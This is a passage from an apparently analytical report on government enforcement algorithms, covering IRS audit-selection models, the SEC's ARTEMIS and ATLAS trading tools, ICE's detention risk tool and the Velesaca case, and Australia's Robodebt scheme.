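| Individual return classification | Controlled pilot against human classifiers; tests on past data | No process for comparing it with earlier methods |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Tests on past audits; no randomised trial | No separate data on the audits it led to |
| Large Partnership Compliance | Performance tests; no pilot | No closed audits |

The early tests, especially the controlled pilot, are some evidence that the models work. But the IRS retrains them on new returns, and tax law and taxpayers' behaviour change, so a good result in one year may not last. TIGTA asked for a plan to measure the models' performance continuously. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and to new Treasury guidance on AI.

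Once the 14 classifiers had moved to other work, the IRS no longer had a routine supply of human decisions to compare with the model's, and that baseline is hard to recreate later. The IRS could have kept a few classifiers reviewing a random set of returns. In 2023, GAO had recommended that the IRS create new codes to track the resources and results of its large partnership audits, but the IRS disagreed.

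By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 partnership cases, and TIGTA found that 33 of them (92%) had ended with no change. The other three either led to an adjustment or closed without an examination, but TIGTA redacted the number in each group. By comparison, the no-change rate among all partnership audits for tax year 2021 was 47%.

These early results probably exaggerate the problem, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. If all 46 remaining cases led to adjustments, 33 of the 82 (40%) would have ended with no change. If none did, the figure would be about 96%. The final rate could be better or worse than 47%, but it would be better only if nearly all the remaining audits led to adjustments. The 47% is also a poor benchmark because it includes partnerships of every size. A high no-change rate might still be worth accepting if the audits that did lead to adjustments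 found enough money. TIGTA cites research, conducted with IRS participation, that found audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every dollar spent.

TIGTA found that 2,204 qualifying returns filed after February 2023 never went through the model because the IRS ran it only once for the tax year. These returns were only 0.8% of the total, but they were not a random sample. Partnerships whose financial year ends in a month other than December often file later, and almost all of the 82 selected partnerships had a December year-end. TIGTA warned that a large partnership could use this gap to escape a layer of review.

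The IRS replied that other programmes could still pick up the missing returns. It had run the model once because it was short of staff and wanted to give auditors enough time before the legal deadline, usually three years after filing. It agreed to run the selection process several times a year. An advantage of a written system is that inspectors could use the date of the run to identify exactly which returns the model had excluded. They would struggle to count the files that human screeners never opened.

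Another IRS project identified suspicious partnerships by their balance-sheet discrepancies, and in October 2023 the agency wrote to 483 of them. Of these, 163 did not reply, and the IRS rejected the replies of another 182. Contrary to what it had told the public, it then decided not to audit any of the 483 over the letters, because the legal deadline was approaching and it wanted its staff for higher-priority work, including the partnership programme that used AI. The IRS had found returns that it thought deserved an audit but lacked the staff to audit them.

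### An incomplete list of systems

Inspectors also need to know which systems exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI in the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025. The agency had reported ten in August 2022. Seventy-seven of the 126 were still in development. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 of the 126, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, the software produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to start an audit or investigation.

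The IRS treated 65 of the 126 systems as too sensitive for public reporting or as research it did not have to report, so the public could learn about fewer than half of them from the official list. GAO could see the whole inventory and report on it to Congress.

But the internal inventory also had gaps. It omitted several contractor tools that the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit used to gather online information and help build criminal cases. Officials told GAO that they had not realised the requirement applied to contractors' tools, and that the 2024 federal reporting rules were unclear. They also worried about revealing information outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses to the inventory. GAO suggested that the IRS could list sensitive tools in general terms and keep the details in a separate inventory. The agency's own reviewers would then at least know the tools existed.

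IRS officials responsible for the agency's contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, told GAO they hadn't known the company used AI. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting, yet by May 2025 the agency had not searched its existing contracts for other AI uses it might have missed.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the 126 inventory entries, and more than a quarter of the 126 did not state how the system would benefit the agency. One entry covered a model the IRS had built to help select returns for research audits. Two other parts of the agency had since begun using it to select returns for suspected non-compliance, and all three uses shared the same entry. The IRS thought this was acceptable because the goals were similar, but GAO argued that each use could carry its own risks and needed a separate assessment. Although the inventory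 listed the model, a reader could easily miss that a research tool was also being used for enforcement.

### Fewer people to run and check them

The IRS lost much of its staff while its use of AI was growing. Rogelberg (2026), in *It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was*, reports that cuts beginning in February 2025 eliminated more than a quarter of the agency's workforce of 100,000. Cohn (2026), in *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*, puts the reduction at nearly a third.

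The cuts affected the people who built the models and those who checked them. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. That team stopped reviewing the quality of inventory entries in early 2025 and accepted some that contained little more than a name and a contact. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended its central reviews of AI projects, this time because federal guidance was changing. It restored some of them for high-impact uses in February 2026.

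TIGTA (2025) reported in October that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the lost workers. In August the Treasury's chief information officer had told its IT organisations to start using approved AI tools immediately. But audit models depend on auditors, who pursue the cases a model selects and whose results help the IRS train and test later versions. IRS officials warned GAO that fewer audits might leave too little data to do this reliably. One said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns because there might be nobody to carry out the audits. The unit responsible for partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 200 that year, nearly half of them revenue agents.

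Some gaps in the evidence have causes other than staff shortages. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a TIGTA report from September 2026 on how the IRS manages the risks of AI. The inspectors looked for records of data testing in five cases and found none in four. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to document or standardise the procedure. The checks may have been sound, but later inspectors can't tell, just as TIGTA could not judge the IRS's old screening criteria without records of which applications they had affected.

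The IRS told TIGTA that it had since adopted standard procedures, and it promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI at the time and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

The agency's leadership wants to go further with AI. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but that its headcount had barely changed since the cuts. A month later, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported TIGTA's view that staffing was in line with historical levels, but that the rapid cuts had driven out many experienced employees.

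New hires may not replace what those employees knew. In 2025 the IRS's short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audits, and a hiring freeze prevented it from using its special authority to recruit data scientists directly. Between February and June 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, repeatedly asked IRS officials to justify individual contracts. The officials told GAO they struggled to answer some of the questions because the procurement staff who best understood the technical details had left.

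## How the SEC's tools pick trades and advisers to investigate

The IRS can check its models against random audits, but the SEC has nothing similar for insider trading, which is unlawfully buying or selling shares using important information that the public doesn't yet have. The SEC's technologists therefore had to build tools to find suspicious trades without a reliable record of who was guilty. Engstrom and Ho describe how two of these tools worked around 2020, along with another that helped staff choose which investment advisers to examine.

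### From a company announcement to a list of traders

The Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System (ARTEMIS) looked for repeat offenders. According to a 2016 speech by the SEC's chair, it analysed patterns among traders in a database of more than six billion records of share and option trades. The newer Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System (ATLAS) looked for first-time offenders, who are probably harder to find because a single well-timed trade could easily be luck.

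Both tools needed staff to help identify suspects. The ARTEMIS process typically started with a company whose share price had moved sharply. Listed companies must report important events on Form 8-K, and SEC analysts ran these forms through two programs. One sorted them by type of event, such as a takeover, the dismissal of a chief executive or a regulator's decision on a new drug. The other flagged events that might deserve investigation. An examiner then reviewed the results and decided whether to go further.

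An examiner who wanted to continue prepared a "bluesheet" request, which asks brokers for records of trading in the company's shares, including each customer's name, address and social security number. Staff had to work out which brokers had handled the shares and how far back to look. ARTEMIS and ATLAS then compared the new records with those from earlier requests and marked the outliers as suspicious. Enforcement staff still decided whether to open a case.

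SEC staff's earlier requests for trading records limited what the tools could find. Engstrom and Ho point out that the SEC trained both tools only on trades that staff had previously asked about, so a trade could look unusual only by comparison with trading that had already attracted suspicion. If staff had mostly requested records about drug companies, for example, the tools would have had little relevant data when a bank was taken over. An outsider who read only the models' specifications would not notice this gap.

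In 2016 the SEC approved a plan for a central record of every order and trade in US shares and options, which could eventually give such tools a view of the whole market. In the meantime, the tools depended on brokers to send accurate records. Citigroup paid a $7 million fine that year for sending 2,382 faulty responses to requests for trading records, known as bluesheets, between 1999 and 2014. It blamed the faults on a coding error.

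### Learning from people who lost money

ARTEMIS used unsupervised anomaly detection, as the newer IRS models do. ATLAS used a one-class support vector machine, which needs examples of only one kind of trade, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from both honest and dishonest ones. It draws a boundary around those examples and treats anything outside as an outlier.

The SEC lacked reliable examples, so it trained ATLAS on trades that had lost money and then applied it to trades that had made money. Most losing trades are probably honest, because someone with a good tip seldom loses.

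Suppose six people trade a company's shares shortly before it announces a takeover. Four lose money betting that the price will fall, and two make money betting that it will rise.

| Trader | Result | Size compared with the trader's usual trade | Trades in this company over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss | 0.8 times | 9 |
| B | Loss | 1.0 times | 12 |
| C | Loss | 1.3 times | 7 |
| D | Loss | 1.1 times | 10 |
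| E | Profit | 1.2 times | 8 |
| F | Profit | 11 times | 0 |

The method learns from A to D that ordinary trades in this company are roughly normal in size and come from people who trade in it often. E fits that description and F does not, so the tool flags F. The flag does not show whether F had a tip from an insider or had just inherited some money and read a rumour in the newspaper.

In the standard version of the method, the boundary comes from the function

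f(x) = w · φ(x) − ρ

Here x is the list of a trade's features, and φ transforms them so that a curved boundary around the losing trades becomes a straight one. The method calculates the weights w and the cut-off ρ from the losing trades. A trade counts as ordinary if f(x) is zero or more and as an outlier if f(x) is negative. The builders must choose ν, the largest share of the losing trades that the boundary may leave outside.

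ATLAS relied on the assumption that, over time, honest winners trade much as losers do. If that is true and ν is 1%, up to about 1% of honest winners will also fall outside the boundary and be flagged. Suppose 20 of 10,000 winning trades relied on inside information. The tool might flag about 100 honest trades. If it also caught 15 of the 20 dishonest ones, staff would receive 115 trades, only 13% of which relied on inside information. A smaller ν would flag fewer honest trades but would probably miss more dishonest ones.

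The assumption is reasonable where luck separates the winners from the losers. It is weaker for skilled investors, who may bet more when their research is good and so win more often and trade differently from losers. The method can also miss an insider who trades the usual amounts in a familiar company. Someone who knew which features the tool used could do this on purpose, so the SEC has a good reason to keep those features secret. Engstrom and Ho worry that secrecy would work less well against large investment banks, which employ people who might be able to reverse-engineer the tools.

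### Reading advisers' paperwork

The SEC also examines firms to check that they follow the rules. In late 2018 it was responsible for more than 13,200 investment advisers, about 10,000 mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, and roughly 3,800 broker-dealers. The agency used its adviser tool to help decide which advisers should get the closest attention.

Advisers must file Form ADV, which covers their services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, partly in their own words. The SEC's software extracted the text and divided it by question. It then grouped similar documents and looked for unusual ones. A random forest labelled each adviser as high, medium or low risk, and the SEC passed the high-risk names to enforcement staff.

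The SEC trained the random forest on earlier forms linked to referrals to its enforcement division, so, like a model trained on past audits, it could repeat officials' earlier choices about where to look. Engstrom and Ho compare this to predictive policing, where a model can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods because earlier patrols made arrests there.

Staff received an explanation with each high-risk label, listing how much weight the model had given each feature. The SEC calculated these weights using Gini importance, which normally measures how useful a feature is across the whole forest. From that measure by itself, an examiner can learn what the model generally relies on, but not why the model gave a particular adviser a high score.

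Enforcement staff were often unimpressed when a model labeled a filing dozens of pages long "high risk" without explanation. They wanted to know which section had triggered the label and why, and their questions pushed the SEC's technologists to make the models easier to explain. Engstrom and Ho suggest that this kind of pressure could act as "internal" due process, a check by an agency's own employees instead of a judge.

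The staff had this influence because they were free to ignore the tools, so the technologists had to persuade them. Officials commonly had this freedom at the time. Ho told Stanford Law School that the researchers had seen "very few instances" of algorithms truly displacing officials' final discretion. If SEC managers had made the tools compulsory, the technologists would have had less reason to answer the staff's sceptical questions.

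### What each tool leaves behind

A supervisor or inspector general could read the form an adviser had written, look at the adviser tool's list of weights and judge whether its risk label made sense. The trading tools flagged trades, but the SEC did not disclose the features they used. Its staff described those in ATLAS as "intuitive" and gave Engstrom and Ho only a general idea of what they might include, such as the size of a trade or how long before an announcement it took place.

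The bluesheet requests could partly make up for this. They record which companies' shares staff asked about and for what period. An inspector could compare the requests with the events the software flagged and might find, for example, that staff regularly passed over suspicious trading in one industry. This would be evidence about the staff's choices even if the inspector did not understand the anomaly model.

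But the adviser tool's explanations went to SEC staff, not to the advisers or the public. An adviser would also struggle to use an explanation in court, since a decision to examine a firm is not usually a final action that the firm can challenge. If *Chaney* rests on the difficulty of reconstructing an agency's reasons, a court would have somewhat more reason to review the adviser tool than the trading tools.

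Engstrom and Ho found that some officials piloted AI where courts were unlikely to examine it. This comes from interviews for *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study of about 140 federal departments and agencies. The finding concerns federal agencies generally, and Engstrom and Ho do not accuse the SEC of choosing its tools this way.

### What the SEC has disclosed since

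The SEC has expanded its use of AI since 2020, but its main public documents contain little information about enforcement. In August 2025, *SEC Creates Task Force to Tap Artificial Intelligence* (SEC, 2025) announced a group to speed up the use of AI across the agency, led by chief AI officer Valerie Szczepanik, a former assistant director in the enforcement division. The January 2026 version of the SEC's web page *Artificial Intelligence at the SEC* describes the task force's duties and links to an inventory of the agency's AI uses for 2025. The page names no enforcement tool, so it does not show whether staff still use ARTEMIS, ATLAS or the adviser tool.

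The SEC had 28 entries in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiled. Gerig's presentation about the SEC's data cites the agency's own inventory for a system that reviews and summarises public comment letters. That system could affect how the SEC makes rules, but it does not choose whom to investigate. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) argues that AI could improve market surveillance, examinations and enforcement, but it is not evidence that the SEC has adopted such tools.

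An inventory may also leave out sensitive systems. Szczepanik (2025) explains in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* that the SEC plans to ask its divisions which uses it should withhold from the public. The chief AI officer would review each request with the agency's lawyers, and every division would have to certify each year that its list was complete. Someone inside the SEC would then at least have a full list, which the IRS lacked. In September 2025, however, the SEC was still drafting its risk framework for AI and had not yet developed a process for checking that high-impact systems met the minimum federal safeguards.

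The SEC's own technologists built the tools that Engstrom and Ho studied, so the agency could in principle inspect them in full. But it now buys many of its AI products as commercial software. According to Szczepanik, the contractors typically own the intellectual property, and the SEC may not have access to the code or the model's weights. If the SEC used such a product to select cases, it might be unable to explain those selections to a court or inspector.

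The public might not see a separate entry for a commercial product either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report some uses of off-the-shelf software together, because listing each one would be impractical. Combined reporting is sensible for software that tidies up emails, but it would be a poor way to account for software that ranks investment firms by risk.

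### Changing priorities without changing a model

Even a complete list of the SEC's models would show only part of its enforcement priorities, because the agency's leaders also decide which cases to pursue. In 2025, for example, they changed its approach to cryptocurrency by dropping cases it had already brought.

Mark Uyeda, a commissioner who had been acting chairman earlier that year, described the change in a May 2025 speech, *Remarks at the "SEC Speaks" Conference 2025* (SEC, 2025). The SEC had dismissed crypto cases in which the only alleged violation was generally a failure to register the sale of a digital token, and had set up a task force to consider when crypto assets count as securities. Uyeda, speaking for himself and not the commission, welcomed a "move away from regulation by enforcement", the practice of setting policy by suing firms instead of writing rules. He accused the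 previous leadership of straying from the SEC's mission into social issues.

The SEC could have made this change without altering ARTEMIS or ATLAS. Staff used those tools to look for insider trading, and the dismissed cases were mostly about registration. Even if a model had flagged the crypto firms, its scores could have stayed the same while the commissioners decided not to pursue the firms. An inspector who compared the model's objective before and after January 2025 would have found no difference. Detecting the change would require a record of what happened to cases after staff opened them, including who closed each one and why.

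Leaders can also redirect enforcement at earlier stages. They could move investigators to another unit, require more evidence to open a case, or tell staff to request trading data less often. Each decision would affect whom the SEC pursued, and none would appear in a model's specification.

The crypto decision was at least public, since Uyeda listed the dismissals in a speech and defended them. Investors who thought the SEC was abandoning them knew whom to blame and could complain to Congress. By contrast, Velikonja found that when large cases against Wall Street firms declined in 2017, the SEC's leaders denied any change.

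They had much less chance of getting a court to test the reasons, because dropping a crypto case didn't require the kind of explanation that repealing a rule does. For example, the SEC adopted a rule in 2024 that required companies to disclose climate risks, then voted in March 2025 to stop defending it in court. By his account, Uyeda opposed repealing the rule partly because the SEC would have had to address the many factual findings in an 885-page document, and opponents would probably have sued.

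## The immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people the government wants to deport. Its officers use a program that recommends what to do with each person they take into custody, and in June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the program could make. The SEC's leaders, by contrast, dropped their crypto cases without changing any software.

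### How the tool worked

The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions, whatever risk they pose. While other people's deportation cases continue, an ICE officer can choose to keep them in detention, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without a bond. To be released, they have to satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend future hearings.

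ICE launched the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationwide in January 2013 to guide detention decisions. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes its four parts. An officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness. The program then checked whether the law required detention, and calculated separate scores for danger to the public and risk of flight. The officer had to ask dozens of questions, which could take half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a 2018 public records lawsuit.

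The danger score depended on how many crimes a person had committed and how serious and recent they were. Much of this information came from an FBI database. The flight score originally gave weight to family, a stable address, length of residence and having a lawyer. The program converted each score into a low, medium or high risk level. For example, someone with a shoplifting offence and a traffic offence could count as a medium danger.

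The program combined the two levels into one of four recommendations: release, detain with the option of bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer then agreed or disagreed, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor made the final decision.

### How overrides shaped the tool

ICE judged the tool by how often supervisors overrode it. Research by Koulish and the political scientist Ernesto Calvo, cited by Koulish and Evans, found that supervisors overrode recommendations more often for low-risk people than for high-risk people. Most of the pressure to change the tool was therefore towards detention. The designers responded by changing the scores, the severity assigned to particular crimes and the thresholds, so that the same history produced a higher risk level.

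An override rate measures how often supervisors reject the tool's recommendations, not whether the people they release later miss hearings or commit crimes. By trying to lower the rate, ICE was adjusting the tool to match its supervisors' decisions, including those of any who were too quick to detain.

ICE also edited the tool to follow political priorities. In February 2015, after President Obama announced a focus on criminals and recent arrivals, the agency made the date of entry the main factor in flight risk. People who had entered without authorisation after January 1, 2014 could no longer get a low flight score. The tool stopped recommending bond for anyone, and recommended release only for people with low scores for both danger and flight.

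The Trump administration told officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike. In New York, supervisors overrode the tool's recommendations for people who posed a low danger about 15% of the time that month and almost 40% of the time in May. ICE removed the release recommendation in June, and the override rate quickly fell.

That fall is easy to misread because the June edit changed which decisions counted as overrides. Before June, a supervisor who detained someone with two low scores had to override a recommendation to release them. Afterwards the tool made no such recommendation, so the same decision no longer counted as an override. The edit made it easier to detain low-risk people and also removed a sign that supervisors were doing so against the tool's advice.

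### How the change came to light

The public learned of the edit a year later, when Reuters reported it in June 2018 and an ICE spokesman confirmed it. The tool could still leave the decision to a supervisor, so Vice's summary of the Reuters investigation slightly overstated the change when it said the tool now always recommended detention. ICE told reporters that the tool could also still make bond recommendations, but Koulish and Evans found none in the New York data after February 2015.

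BuzzFeed News asked for all records from the modification that mentioned the tool, and ICE found 21 pages. BuzzFeed News also requested the tool's code in August 2018. ICE replied in June 2019 that the code was already public and sent links, but a month later ICE (2019) admitted that it had provided the links in error.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue to get data on individual cases. The records included the scores, the recommendations, the final decisions and the version of the tool officers had used. A separate article, *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), was the first to publish the tool's methodology, seven years after its national launch.

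### What happened in New York

David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, analysed the data for the NYCLU. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) reproduces his results for people the tool rated as a low risk of both danger and flight.

| Final decision | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
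| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

The share of low-risk people whom ICE released or offered bond therefore fell from 47% to about 4%. The NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, gives 3% instead of 4%, apparently because it leaves out the three people eligible for bond.

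But the 47% is an average over more than four years, and the share fell during that period. Koulish and Evans found that ICE detained 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014 and about two-thirds after the February 2015 edit. So just before Trump took office, the share who had a chance to leave was closer to a third than a half.

The earlier fall was also larger among everyone eligible for release, whatever their risk. ICE detained 60% of them without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015, 94% in 2016 and 97% in 2017. Part of the 2015 jump may reflect a change in whom ICE arrested, since the people it detained that year were more likely to have high danger scores. But that does not explain why ICE also detained more of those with low scores.

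In New York, the 2017 edit could directly affect only a small group, because the tool had already stopped recommending release for everyone else. If ICE had kept releasing low-risk people or offering them bond at the earlier rates, about 105 to 150 of the 322 would have had a chance to leave, instead of 12. Talbert writes that the edit changed outcomes for thousands of people nationwide, and cites a study estimating that it cut releases by half.

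If that estimate is right, the edit alone probably does not explain why releases of low-risk people in New York fell by more than 90%. Supervisors there could still release people but almost never did, and they had begun rejecting the tool's advice before ICE changed it. Officials in different offices can change their decisions together quickly when their leaders signal what they want, but the edit reached every field office at once, including any whose supervisors had been content to follow the old recommendations.

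### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people detained by its New York office. They alleged that the office had a secret "No-Release Policy". An immigration judge soon refused bond to the lead plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, because of his drink-driving convictions. The lawsuit could still proceed because it concerned whether ICE had considered each person's case at all.

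The plaintiffs argued that the policy violated immigration law and the constitutional right to due process. They also relied on the *Accardi* principle, which requires an agency to follow its own regulations, and on the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that an agency explain a change of policy. They further accused ICE of violating the Rehabilitation Act by ignoring people's disabilities.

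ICE denied having a no-release policy and did not argue that one would be lawful. A deputy director of the New York office swore that officers considered every case individually, and pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. The agency's lawyers added that the plaintiffs could not identify any regulation, letter or memo containing the policy.

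Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020. A federal statute prevents courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary decision to detain a particular person, but he treated the case as a challenge to a general policy that stopped officers from using their discretion. He held that a court can infer a final policy from what an agency does, even if the policy is unwritten. One of his precedents was *McLouth*, in which the Environmental Protection Agency had departed from its model in only four of 100 cases.

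The judge concluded from the figures that the policy probably existed. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested suddenly became more dangerous in 2017, and the records showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. He did not think he needed to find the exact date between 2015 and 2017 when the practice changed. But he refused to grant any relief on the disability claim, partly because the plaintiffs had no data to support it.

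ICE also argued that detainees could ask an immigration judge for bond. Hellerstein replied that this would not make up for the weeks or months they spent in detention before a hearing. According to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people whose requests they heard, which suggests that ICE was detaining many people a judge would have released.

The tool's scores were important evidence because they let the plaintiffs compare how ICE treated people it had rated as low risk in different years. If ICE had kept only a list of arrests and releases, it could more easily have argued that it was now arresting riskier people. ICE had changed the scoring formula several times, but the 2015 changes mostly made it harder to get a low score. The low-risk people ICE detained after 2017 had therefore generally passed a stricter test than those it released in 2013.

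### The injunction and the settlement

The injunction barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017, but did not order ICE to restore the tool's release recommendation. Hellerstein did not decide whether the edit was a rule that required public comment. Talbert thinks the case for calling it a rule is stronger than it is for the disability software that restricted examiners' reasoning, because ICE removed an outcome altogether.

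ICE appealed in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In a brief that December, the NYCLU (2020) said an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive policy to comply with the injunction. The New York office was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to adopt a blanket no-release policy in New York. For three years, its officers would normally decide each case within 48 hours of arrest and record their main reasons on a worksheet. ICE would send the plaintiffs' lawyers the worksheets every month and, every quarter, data on each person's scores, the tool's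 recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision.

This gave outsiders regular access to the kind of log that people challenging enforcement choices usually lack. But ICE remained free to change the tool, and if it removed one of the data fields, ICE only had to tell the lawyers. The tool still could not recommend release by itself. ICE agreed to remind officers that release was always available and that the tool did not make the final decision.

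In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reported. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the New York office had released 0.8% of the people covered and offered bond to 0.4%. Together, these rates were lower than those that had led to the lawsuit. In the last 14 months of that period, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's description of the plaintiffs' motion.

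Most of this happened under President Biden, so who was president does not by itself explain the practice. The plaintiffs said ICE kept people in detention even when they were a low flight risk, though some detainees may have been dangerous.

The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the judge ordered ICE to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to comply, and that each day it failed to do so would add a day of monitoring. Five years after the first injunction, the lawyers could prove much faster than before what the office was doing, but neither the proof nor the court's orders had made it release more people.

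### Who was watching the tool

When ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017, no office was responsible for checking how officers used the tool. The office that oversaw the assessment process had disbanded five months earlier, in January, and ICE had never reassigned the job, according to a June 2024 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the report.

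The inspectors also found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. Nine of its 25 field offices completed less than three-quarters of the required assessments, while ten completed at least 90%. Offices therefore applied the single national formula unevenly, and the tool's data omit many cases.

The report focused mainly on releases. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 (about 3%) of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. The inspectors examined 266 of those releases and found that officers had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, HSToday reported. The concern is reasonable, since 328 of the people released had high danger scores. But checking where officers departed from the tool's recommendations could not show whether they had wrongly detained low-risk people, because the tool no longer recommended releasing them. An officer who wanted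 to avoid criticism would have had a reason to detain.

### Arrests and detention since 2025

Talbert wrote in May 2026 that ICE was still expanding its use of algorithmic tools. A tool that helps choose whom to arrest may be harder for outsiders to examine than the RCA, which is supposed to produce a record for everyone in custody. Outsiders would also need records of the people an arrest tool did not select to test it in the same way.

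In New York in 2025, whom ICE arrested depended partly on who was easy to find. According to New York Times reporting cited by Newsday, ICE made at least 2,365 arrests in the region between late January and late June, nearly 200% more than in the five months before Trump's return. About half the people arrested since then had been told to come to federal offices, typically for routine required appointments. Keeping such an appointment is at least some evidence that someone will attend a hearing, which is what the flight score is supposed to predict.

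The government also tried to narrow later review by immigration judges, which ICE had relied on in its defence in *Velesaca*. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from those judges, restricted access to bond hearings in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* (2025). A federal court rejected that decision in November 2025. The New York Immigration Coalition's *Federal Court Protects Immigrant New Yorkers’ Right to Bond* (2025) explained that immigrants could again ask for a hearing for the time being, but the judge could still deny bond.

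## Automated debt and fraud enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

In New York, ICE supervisors still had to approve each decision to detain someone, but Australia's welfare agency took its officers out of most cases when it automated the recovery of overpaid benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and lasted until late 2019. The agency used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Over roughly the same period, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly by using a model that scored their applications for risk. Public inquiries later examined both cases in unusual detail, so the two cases are a good test of the claim that automation leaves nobody responsible.

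### How Robodebt created debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients can earn a small amount without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by part of a dollar. The tax office had pay records from employers, but these often gave a single total for the financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

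Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly declares no income while she is on benefits. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight. If the rules let her earn A$150 (an illustrative figure) and take away 50 cents for each dollar above it, her supposed overpayment is

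0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175 per fortnight

or 13 × A$175 = A$2,275 over the half year, although she received exactly what the law allowed. The agency could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to about A$2,500.

The result depended on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job lasted from July to December, the software would have assigned her A$1,000 for each fortnight of that period and nothing afterwards, and she would have had no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

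Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The method therefore worked worst for people who moved in and out of work, a common reason to need benefits.

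### Who had to prove what

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, compared the scheme with earlier practice. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had matched tax and welfare records for years. Before Robodebt, it selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Officers sometimes averaged income too, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

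Under Robodebt the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. A shortage of staff had forced officials to choose the strongest cases, but automation removed most of that need. It also led the department to pursue weaker cases, because earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money for those years.

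The letters told people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. It could do the same if they confirmed the annual figure, which many did because it was correct. Nobody warned them how the department would use their answer. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, and some of the employers had since closed. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

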